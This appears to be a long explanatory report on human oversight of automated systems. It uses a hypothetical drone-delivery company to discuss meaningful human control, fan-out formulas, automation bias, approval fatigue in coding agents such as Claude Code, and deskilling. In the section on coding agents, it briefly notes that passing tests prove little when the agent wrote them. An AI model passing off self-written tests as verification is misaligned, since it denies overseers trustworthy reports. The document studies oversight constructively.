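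Van Diggelen and colleagues propose evaluating a design by measuring whether people feel in control, whether they have the expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethically appropriate. In an early trial, eight soldiers worked with robots in a virtual-reality mission set after an explosion in a block of flats. Several said that control was important but that they should not have to approve many of the robots' activities, so the researchers added a requirement to limit communication load. The soldiers also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The trial did not measure whether they would have caught a robot's mistakes.

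*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", because armies already delegate to subordinate commanders who have their own autonomy. Changing the word would not remove the need to check what the person in command knows and can do.

### What an interface can supply

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the human supervisor in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

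Causal power means that the supervisor can make a relevant difference. A supervisor lacks it if the stop button is broken or if everyone ignores their objections by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve. Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which may be impossible for someone who is exhausted or extremely bored. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

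Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that typically help or hinder these conditions. Five belong to the technical design, such as ways to intervene and explanations of the system's output. In their overview, all five help with causal power or epistemic access, but none helps with self-control or fitting intentions. Applied to the control room, their analysis gives roughly this division:

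| Condition | What the interface can supply | What depends on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A working reject button, manual control | Time to use them, authority to cancel a delivery |
| Epistemic access | Clear pictures, explanations, a selection of cases to review | Training, expertise, time to look |
| Self-control | Little directly | Rest, interesting work, a manageable load |
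| Fitting intentions | Little directly | Motivation, no conflicting targets, sensible accountability |

If the drone company paid its supervisors by the parcel, they would have what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict, even with an excellent interface, because they would be responsible for preventing dangerous landings but would lose money when they did. Holding supervisors accountable by having them justify their decisions may make them more careful, but if they must file a report only when they reject a landing, they may reject too few.

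The division is not absolute. People who see a machine's proposal first tend to notice evidence that supports it, so an interface could hide the drone's proposal until the supervisor has judged the picture. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may not be able to prevent bad intentions, but satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

The conditions also affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A supervisor with no real power to intervene may therefore also feel less involved.

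### A model of ethical teams

In *Modeling and Guiding the Creation of Ethical Human-AI Teams*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues consider the whole team rather than one supervisor. Their model starts with requirements from outside the team: people should take courses in the ethical use of AI, there should be a common baseline for AI ethics, and someone should evaluate the team's interactions and outputs against internal standards and external regulations.

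Each human and AI system in the team has an "ethical ideology", which shows in how they communicate and work. Through repeated interaction, these form a shared ideology, which then influences the individual members. In this model, the AI must therefore be able to adapt to its team. The results include mutual trust and shared understanding, which help the team stay ethical, and practical examples that the rest of society can learn from.

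*Modeling and Guiding the Creation of Ethical Human-AI Teams* derives the model from a review of research on ethical AI and ethical teamwork, and does not test it with an experiment. A study of how an AI teammate's ethics affects trust could test one of the model's links, but not the claim that a team forms a shared ideology that keeps it ethical. The adaptation the model recommends also carries a risk, because a drone that adapted to a hurried control room might learn that approving doubtful landings is normal. The outside evaluation is the most usable part for a designer, but it needs specific requirements, which the model does not provide.

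### Deriving a requirement for the drones

The drone company's present design violates the principle that a person decides before anyone is put at risk, because a drone that gets no reply within two minutes carries out its own proposal. Better training for supervisors would not fix this. The drone has to wait for approval, and since it cannot hover forever, it also needs somewhere to go. The company could decide in advance that a drone without an answer returns to its depot, which is a form of prior control.

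A requirement to wait for approval does not help if the software wrongly classifies a garden as empty, because the drone will then land without sending a request. The principle therefore also needs a requirement for escalation. To test it, testers could build on the trampoline example by staging some gardens with people but no toys and others with toys but no people.

The supervisor's judgement needs a requirement too, because a person who approves everything has technically made a decision each time. The company might adapt the earlier requirement about seeded errors:

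*With twenty drones per supervisor, in the last two hours of an eight-hour shift, the supervisor shall approve no more than 1 per cent of seeded proposals to land within ten metres of a person, and shall approve at least 95 per cent of safe proposals within two minutes.*

The second half again rules out blanket rejection, and the time limit means that letting every request expire fails too.

The 1 per cent limit needs a justification. The company's 120 drones make 48 wrong proposals in eight hours. Suppose that one in six of these, or eight a day, would mean landing near a person. If the company flies eight hours a day all year, there will be 2,920 dangerous proposals. Suppose also that, after consulting residents, the company decides to tolerate at most 30 such landings a year, most of which would injure nobody. Dividing 30 by 2,920 gives a limit of about 1 per cent.

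A requirement based on a fixed number of landings becomes stricter as the fleet grows. With 1,200 drones there would be 29,200 dangerous proposals a year, and supervisors could approve only about 0.1 per cent of them. If people cannot be that accurate, the company has to make its drones propose fewer dangerous landings before it buys more. One could reasonably argue that a fleet serving ten times as many people may fairly cause more incidents, since each resident's risk could stay the same. The company should settle this question before choosing the threshold.

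The entries in the company's Value Register might then look like this:

| Actor | Condition | Threshold | Design feature | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | A person is within ten metres of the landing spot | Sends a request in at least 999 of 1,000 cases | Software that treats doubtful shapes as people | Staged gardens with different mixes of people and toys |
| Drone | No supervisor has approved the landing | Never descends below 30 metres | Lock on descent, return to depot after two minutes | Simulated shifts in which testers withhold replies |
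| Supervisor | Twenty drones, last two hours of the shift | Approves at most 1% of dangerous landings and at least 95% of safe ones in time | Picture of the whole garden, equally easy approve and reject buttons | Seeded errors among ordinary requests |
| Company | A supervisor rejects a landing | No loss of pay or standing | Rules on pay and appraisal | Audit of staff records |

Showing that an error rate is as low as 1 per cent takes hundreds of seeded errors, so the supervisors' test would have to cover many shifts.

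The lock on descent shifts the burden of having too few supervisors from residents to the company. In the gust front, eighteen of a supervisor's twenty drones would fly home with their parcels instead of acting on their own proposals. The company would lose deliveries, but residents would be safer. Managers would then have a new reason to press supervisors for quick approvals, so the company's own entry in the register matters as much as the lock.

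### When the measure replaces the value

Critics can object that people will focus on meeting the measure and forget the value. Supervisors might learn to recognise the testers' seeded pictures, for instance because all of them show the same three child actors, and so pass the test but still miss real children. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) list the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the challenges for their own method. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) contains a related warning that focusing only on efficiency and performance might erode meaningful control.

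One reply is that managers measure delivery times and staff costs every day, and will probably put these ahead of a value they don't measure. Another is that a company can use several measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way. It could vary the seeded errors, investigate real incidents, and ask supervisors afterwards whether they thought the decisions were right. The Value Register also keeps the original principle next to the requirements. If a drone lands beside a child even though the system passed every test, the company should treat this as evidence that the requirements are wrong.

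These replies are convincing only if someone has the power to reopen the register, because a company that has just saved six salaries has a reason to leave it closed.

Conflicts between values are harder to resolve. A picture of the whole garden helps the supervisor spot a child, but it may also show the neighbours sunbathing. Under IEEE 7000, people rank values instead of trading them off, but ranking safety above privacy does not determine how much privacy to give up for a slightly better picture.

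*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) argues that reasons often fail to settle a choice. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. If the relevant reasons do not favour one option, a system that is supposed to track those reasons has no single right answer.

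Kozlovski considers three proposals for making tracking workable. The first is to track only good reasons, but good reasons often conflict with each other. The second is to define a moral operational design domain, which excludes some options but leaves conflicts among the rest. The third is to rank reasons by how closely they relate to the immediate action, so that a driver's wish to steer gives way to the more distant aim of safety. This could settle every case only if all reasons could be measured on a single scale, and they often have no common unit.

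Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but describes the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that when reasons do not settle a choice, a person can commit to one option and so gain a new reason to choose it. A threshold in a Value Register could be seen as an organisation's version of such a commitment. Recording the threshold lets others see who chose it and challenge them, but does not make it correct. However, Chang's idea is about people shaping their own lives, whereas the company's choice affects other people's gardens. Residents should therefore take part in the ranking, as IEEE 7000 allows.

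Testing can show whether some conflicts are real. The company could blur the neighbours' gardens in the picture and repeat the test with seeded errors. If supervisors still approved no more than 1 per cent of dangerous landings, they would not need the clearer picture. If the figure rose to 3 per cent, protecting the neighbours' privacy would lead to about 58 more landings near people each year, and the company and the residents would have to decide whether to accept that.

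## How many machines can one person supervise?

The drone company's manager guessed that one supervisor could handle thirty drones. A formula from research on people controlling several robots gives the same number. But the formula estimates how many machines a person can keep running, which may be more than the person can judge well.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich derive the formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. A robot works alone for its neglect time (NT) and then needs attention for its interaction time (IT), so one full cycle lasts NT + IT. The robot occupies the person for this fraction of the cycle:

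attention demand = IT / (NT + IT)

If each robot needs a tenth of a person's time, the person has time for ten robots. Fan-out (FO) is therefore one divided by the attention demand:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "plus one" is the robot the person is helping while the others run by themselves.

The company's drones have a neglect time of 29 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, which gives a fan-out of 30. Suppose the company also delivers to an old town centre, where a drone runs into a problem after 9 minutes on average. The fan-out there is 9 / 1 + 1, or 10.

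A longer neglect time does not always mean a better robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that just slowing a robot down can lengthen its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A cleverer robot may also run unattended for longer but need such elaborate instructions that the person saves no time.

### Measuring the quantities

Neglect time depends on the level of performance someone chooses to accept. If the drone company counted a hovering drone as effective because it was not in danger, it would get a longer neglect time, and a higher fan-out, than if it counted only drones that were making progress.

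One way to measure neglect time is to place a robot at a random location, give it a goal and time how long it makes progress. Olsen and Wood tried this for *Fan-out* (2004), but the times they measured were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that the times differed because people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave them short, easy goals, not trusting them with longer ones. People also sometimes kept watching a robot while it was moving. Olsen and Wood switched to "activity time", which runs from a person's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command.

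Interaction time is harder to measure because the person spends much of it thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. They expect the time for choosing and recalling to grow with the number of robots. If the drone company timed its supervisors only from opening a picture to clicking a button, it would miss the time spent choosing and recalling, and a figure measured with ten drones might be too low for twenty.

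Researchers can also measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, but this takes many trials. They can use fewer trials by giving a person more robots than they can use and counting how many are active on average, although an active robot may be doing something useless.

### Time spent waiting

The simple formula works only if the robots take turns. In practice, two drones may need help at once, and one of them has to wait. Cummings and colleagues therefore added waiting time (WT) to the denominator, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) explain in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*:

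FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time includes time in the queue and time before the supervisor notices that a robot needs help. If the company's drones wait one minute on average, their fan-out falls from 30 to 15.5, or from 10 to 5.5 in the old town.

The wait also grows with the number of drones. Suppose that each drone runs into problems at random, that the supervisor's answers vary in length around an average of one minute, and that drones wait for as long as necessary. With exponentially distributed times, a standard queueing calculation gives these results for the company's ordinary routes:

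| Drones per supervisor | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor turns to a request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 24 seconds |
| 20 | 64% | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 30 | 88% | 3 minutes 54 seconds |

With thirty drones, the supervisor would still have seven free minutes an hour, but the average wait would be almost twice the company's two-minute limit. The simple formula overestimates how many machines one person can supervise in any system where a late answer is as bad as no answer.

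By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest team one person can manage is always at least as large as the fan-out estimate, and that it depends partly on the order in which the person helps the robots. The disagreement may be about what it means to manage a team. In the calculation above, a thirty-first drone would still add a few deliveries, because the supervisor has some time left. A company that cared only about deliveries could reasonably add it, but a company that wanted a person to check each doubtful garden within two minutes could not.

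Crandall and Cummings tested the formulas on twelve people who each directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze before it "blew up" with any robots still inside. When a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying an object on video. Participants collected more objects as their teams grew to six robots, but no more with eight. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best number was between four and six.

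Neither formula predicted this reliably. The simple formula gave higher answers when the researchers took their measurements from sessions with more robots, because neglect time depended on how many robots a person supervised. People with two robots intervened to change their routes, while people with eight left them alone until they arrived. The waiting-time formula gave fairly consistent answers, but they were too low. This may be partly because it counts each minute a robot waits as a minute of the person's attention.

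As the teams grew, participants in the experiment also became worse at choosing which robot to help next, according to the researchers' estimate of the best choice. Neither formula covers this effect. The interactions took about as long as before, so a company that monitored only its supervisors' response times could miss the decline.

### A limit on busy time

Some designers limit the share of time a supervisor may be busy, usually to 70 per cent. Under the simple formula, a supervisor can then handle 70 per cent of the fan-out, or 21 drones on the company's ordinary routes and seven in the old town.

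| | Ordinary routes | Old town |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 29 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Interaction time | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Fan-out, simple formula | 30 | 10 |
| Fan-out with one minute of waiting | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| Drones allowed if busy at most 70% of the time | 21 | 7 |

The company's plan for twenty drones per supervisor would barely pass this test. If the average answer took 66 seconds instead of 60, supervisors would be busy about 73 per cent of the time. The plan would fail the waiting-time formula, and supervisors who moved to the old town would have far too many drones.

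The 70 per cent figure has some experimental support. In a 2007 study in *Human Factors*, Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, and the researchers proposed 70 per cent busy time as the point beyond which performance drops. They noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11.

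This is good evidence that people need slack, but weaker evidence for the exact number. Redirecting a missile is a different task from noticing that a drone has overlooked a child, and a supervisor might start missing children when busy 50 per cent of the time. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show surges such as the gust front. The limit is therefore better used as a warning sign than as a requirement on its own. A supervisor who is busy 90 per cent of the time probably has too many drones, but one who is busy 60 per cent of the time may still be tired or approving everything.

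### What the robot can do and what the person expects

The fussing in the maze experiment shows that neglect time mixes the robot's ability with the person's habits. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate the two with a model that uses both how long a robot can work by itself and how long the person *thinks* it can.

The robot's ability sets an upper limit, the potential fan-out. The actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's ability grows. Suppose a drone can fly for 29 minutes without help, but a nervous supervisor spends a minute checking it after every nine. The supervisor then has time for only ten drones, even though the potential fan-out is thirty. A supervisor who expects too much of a robot causes the opposite problem, because the robot finishes or gets stuck long before anyone returns to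 it. (The company's drones avoid some of this by sending requests.)

In *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) describe a simulated escape room they built to measure the two times separately. The player sends robots to fetch coloured letters that open a series of locks. Each time the player instructs a robot, they estimate how long it will work alone. In the simplest version, robots travel in straight lines at a known speed, so the software can calculate the true time. The player cannot watch all the robots continuously, but sees countdown timers based on the estimates. The software records how many robots are active each second.

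In a second version, robots plan routes around walls and traffic and can store several tasks. If the player interrupts a robot, the software has to estimate how long the robot would otherwise have continued, and traffic can make that estimate wrong.

The new model predicted fan-out more accurately than the two most common earlier models, which both overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a new test setting. Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), also reports significantly better predictions across three experiments.

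The main lesson for designers is that better robots do not raise the supervision ratio unless supervisors know how good the robots are. If the company doubled its drones' neglect time with new software but did not tell the supervisors, they might keep checking just as often. Training could correct this. But every extra check may not be a waste of time. The model counts active robots, and a supervisor who checks a drone that seems to be doing well may be the only person who notices that it is about to land in the wrong garden.

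The dissertation also extends the model to commands for a whole group of robots. Perkins found that people need group commands to direct large numbers of robots, but that these commands reduce the observability and directability of each robot. A supervisor who tells forty drones to avoid the harbour gives one command instead of forty, but may not notice that one drone has misinterpreted it.

### Several supervisors sharing robots

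The company could also let its supervisors share drones. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied sharing in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, with 48 participants who searched simulated buildings for explosives. Sixteen worked alone and the others in pairs. Some had six robots that helped to find bombs indoors, and the rest had those six plus eight that swept for mines outdoors. Partners saw the same map, could message each other and could command any robot.

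People in pairs each controlled over 35 per cent fewer robots than people working alone. In the test with bombs only, people in pairs averaged 2.19 robots each and people alone averaged 3.47. Working in pairs made the harder test, with bombs and mines, less demanding. People in pairs answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander, which the researchers used as a sign of spare capacity, and reported 27 per cent less time pressure.

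Whetten and colleagues argue that a lower fan-out can be harmless because performance did not decline. This is a generous reading, since people working alone found 28 mines on average and pairs found only about 30 between them. Their explanation is that most mines lay near the doors of the buildings, and the rest were hard for anyone to find. Pairs who divided the work found more mines. The more unequally two partners shared the minesweeping robots, the more mines they found, with a correlation of 0.89.

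Since the experiment gave the pairs little chance to use their spare capacity, Whetten and colleagues then ran a computer simulation. Its robots performed better the more attention they received, up to a maximum, and became less effective when neglected. An operator at full fan-out could help each robot only as it reached the minimum acceptable level, while one with free time could help sooner and keep the robots well above that level. Total performance was highest when operators left half of their capacity unused. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20 per cent to account for communication.

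The company should not copy the figure of one half, because it comes from the assumptions, which include steady gains from attention and no human errors. The reasoning behind the figure is more useful. Supervisors can use their free minutes to look twice at a doubtful picture or check a drone that has not asked for help, but the company's plan treats those minutes as waste. The simulation also suggests that a company should compare the performance of whole teams before deciding that the highest possible ratio is best.

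### One commander and a hundred vehicles

One person can supervise many more machines by commanding them in groups. The US defence research agency DARPA explored this in its OFFSET programme, which held its last field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report one team's results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and conclude that one person can.

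The vehicles were small drones and ground robots, and the team often added simulated ones. On 16 November, the plan was to launch 91 real vehicles at once in front of visitors. The commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, and the team later added 30 simulated vehicles. Far fewer were active at times, because the exercise disabled many vehicles and batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

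The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the vehicles on a three-dimensional model of the site. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan of preset tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander started each phase of the plan and added tactics when necessary. Software could choose suitable vehicles for a tactic, and the vehicles found their own routes. When commanders could not rely on the software, they had to pick vehicles one by one, which they found tedious and prone to error.

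Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, though Adams and colleagues report 3.2 per cent. On the day of the visit, 16 per cent of estimates were in that range in the first 35 minutes and about 5 per cent afterwards. The longest continuous overload that day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, longer than the drone company allows for a whole decision.

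These figures are a poor guide to an ordinary control room for several reasons. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to develop the system since 2017. Colleagues changed batteries, watched for safety problems and told the commanders which tactics to issue, so "a single human" leaves out much of the staff. About a quarter of the estimates came from shifts planned with roughly thirty vehicles, some of them entirely simulated.

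The workload estimates have gaps too. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used values from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious problem because the task consists largely of looking. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. Some errors probably made workload look too high rather than too low, because stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload.

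Even perfect workload figures would not show that the commanders judged well. A commander who checks nothing may have a comfortable workload, at least until something goes wrong, and one who is briefly overloaded may still make the right choice. Adams and colleagues did not count the machines' wrong decisions or how many of them the commanders corrected.

One commander described a communication failure in which position reports arrived at least half a minute late, but the team kept giving vehicles tasks. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The commander also remembered being overloaded, but a calm commander would have had no better information about where the vehicles were.

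Identifying people and objects was also easier in the exercise than it would be over a real city, because printed tags stood for enemies, civilians and explosives, and the vehicles' cameras could read them with simple software. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload. The drone company's supervisors spend their time on cases that are hard to recognise, such as a child in a garden, with no tags to help.

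### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless taxis show how a high ratio can work outside a military exercise. In November 2023, Cruise, then owned by General Motors, told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its cars were in contact with an assistant for 2 to 4 per cent of their time on the road. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, so these figures don't reflect current staffing, but they allow a rough check of the formula.

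A car that needs help 2 to 4 per cent of the time has a fan-out of 25 to 50 under the simple formula. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars would be busy 30 to 80 per cent of the time. This workload is well below the 70 per cent limit at the low end of the company's range and above it at the high end. Within these ranges, the workload depends more on how often each car needs help than on the number of cars.

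The assistants helped cars find a way past roadworks, for instance, or identify objects they could not classify, but did not drive the cars. Waymo described a similar arrangement in 2024. Its cars can send a question to a person, who answers it or suggests a path. The car's software stays in control and can reject the advice.

One assistant can serve many cars more easily when each car handles emergencies itself and requests help only occasionally. But the assistant is not fully a supervisor, because someone who can only advise a car may lack the authority to correct it, and someone who sees only the cars that request help cannot catch mistakes made by the others. A ratio of twenty cars to one assistant therefore measures how many requests a person can handle. The company needs other evidence to assess the decisions its cars make without requesting help.

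## What happens to human judgement as machines become faster and more reliable?

A supervisor with plenty of time can still let a wrong decision through. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this becomes more likely as machines improve. She was writing about industrial plants where a few operators supervise a largely automatic process. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operators to check that the automation is working and take over when it fails. Taking over is usually hard, because the designers have already automated the responses to the faults they could foresee.

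An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that come from regular practice and a sense of what the plant has been doing recently, and operators who only watch lose both. Bainbridge added that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. When a company installs a machine because it decides faster or weighs more factors than a person could, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

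In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents and further argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. Their claim depends on several separate mechanisms, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Automation bias

A supervisor shows automation bias by approving a drone's landing because the drone is usually right, even though the picture shows a child's foot at the edge of the lawn.

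In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced did so only 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent.

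Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time. The experiment may understate the problem, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists a reason for suspicion that users of a more reliable system would not have. On the other hand, they were reading test images, so no patient would suffer from a mistake.

Training does not seem to remove the bias. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The group given deliberately wrong advice in three cases scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the group given error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course made the physicians more careful.

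Automation bias is among the better-replicated findings in this field, but its size varies widely. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, mostly of medical decision aids, estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, much less than in the mammography experiment.

Researchers also disagree about how much of automation bias is specific to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. If this is right, part of what researchers call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice, and designers would achieve little by reminding supervisors that the advice comes from a machine.

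### Falling vigilance when errors are rare

People also miss things more often when there is seldom anything to find. The best field evidence again comes from breast cancer screening without AI. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

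Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but researchers dispute the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people who rarely see a target get into a rhythm of answering "no" and respond too soon. The effect disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder search tasks and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An undo button would therefore help supervisors correct hasty responses, but it would not help them with targets they never saw.

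A more reliable machine can be safer even if people miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose the drone company's supervisors behaved like these radiologists, missing 12 per cent of wrong proposals today and 30 per cent once new software had made wrong proposals a tenth as common. For the same total number of proposals, they would miss three quarters fewer wrong ones.

| | Wrong proposals in eight hours | Share missed | Wrong proposals that slip through |
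|---|---|---|---|
| 120 drones, today's software | 48 | 12% | 5.8 |
| 120 drones, better software | 4.8 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 480 drones, better software | 19.2 | 30% | 5.8 |
| 1,200 drones, better software | 48 | 30% | 14.4 |

The better software makes the city safer, even though each supervisor has become worse at catching errors. But the company would lose the whole benefit if it used the improvement to fly four times as many drones. It might not notice the loss, because supervisors with ten drones each would now see a wrong proposal about once every two and a half shifts, so it would take months of ordinary work to learn how many they were missing.

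### Loss of situation awareness

A person who approves a machine's decisions may no longer know enough about the situation to recognise a bad one. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness, and people coped worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks increased most clearly when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do, as the delivery drones do when they propose an action.

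Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged this result in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They did not find the expected trade-off among professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. These operators work in crews, follow written procedures and can consult many displays, whereas many of the earlier experiments gave simple tasks to students. The trade-off is therefore well supported in laboratory experiments but disputed for trained crews. A drone supervisor who sees one picture at a time probably works in conditions closer to those of the student experiments.

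Software developers face a version of this problem when they have to judge code written by an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, which are faults that produce no error message. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would show whether this particular work was wrong. Their confidence is more worrying than the missed defects, because people who know they have lost track can at least stop and ask.

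Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use such agents, is more sympathetic to such habits. It found that developers settled for good-enough supervision, and it calls their rules of thumb "necessary adaptations" to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair to the developers, but a rule of thumb works only as long as the agent makes the kinds of errors that the rule catches, and passing tests doesn't help if the agent also wrote them.

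### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop reading them. Some of the largest data sets on it come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before many of its actions. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

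That figure does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. The two figures are not quite comparable, since users may reject a safe plan in favour of a different approach.

By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

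Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

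The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though it may partly reflect who reached fifty requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. But fatigue cannot be the main reason for the poor result, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared what happened to a test environment that wasn't theirs. Professionals working on their own company's database would have more reason to check, so the 13.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

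Independent support comes from a study of 112 primary care clinicians who received automatic reminders about their patients (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, 2017). Clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit, and less likely still when more of the reminders were repeats. However, their response to newly introduced alerts did not decline over the following months. The number and repetition of reminders therefore seem to reduce acceptance more than the passage of time does.

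Experienced users of coding agents also supervise differently from new ones. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. Summaries of the study disagree about how often experienced users intervened. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* stresses that they interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, whereas The Decoder reports that they did not intervene much more often. If Digital Watch is right, some users are replacing approval of each step with more selective supervision, which need not be worse. Counting interruptions cannot show whether it is, just as counting overrides could not show how well the drone supervisors were doing.

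### Loss of skill

Supervisors who stop doing a task may lose the skill to judge it. The most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

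The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

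Whether the doctors lost skill is in dispute. The study was observational, and other things changed along with the AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. In the 734 procedures with AI during the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Unless the AI made the doctors worse while they were using it, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of procedures to lose an ability, although it is long enough to get used to waiting for the AI to highlight an area.

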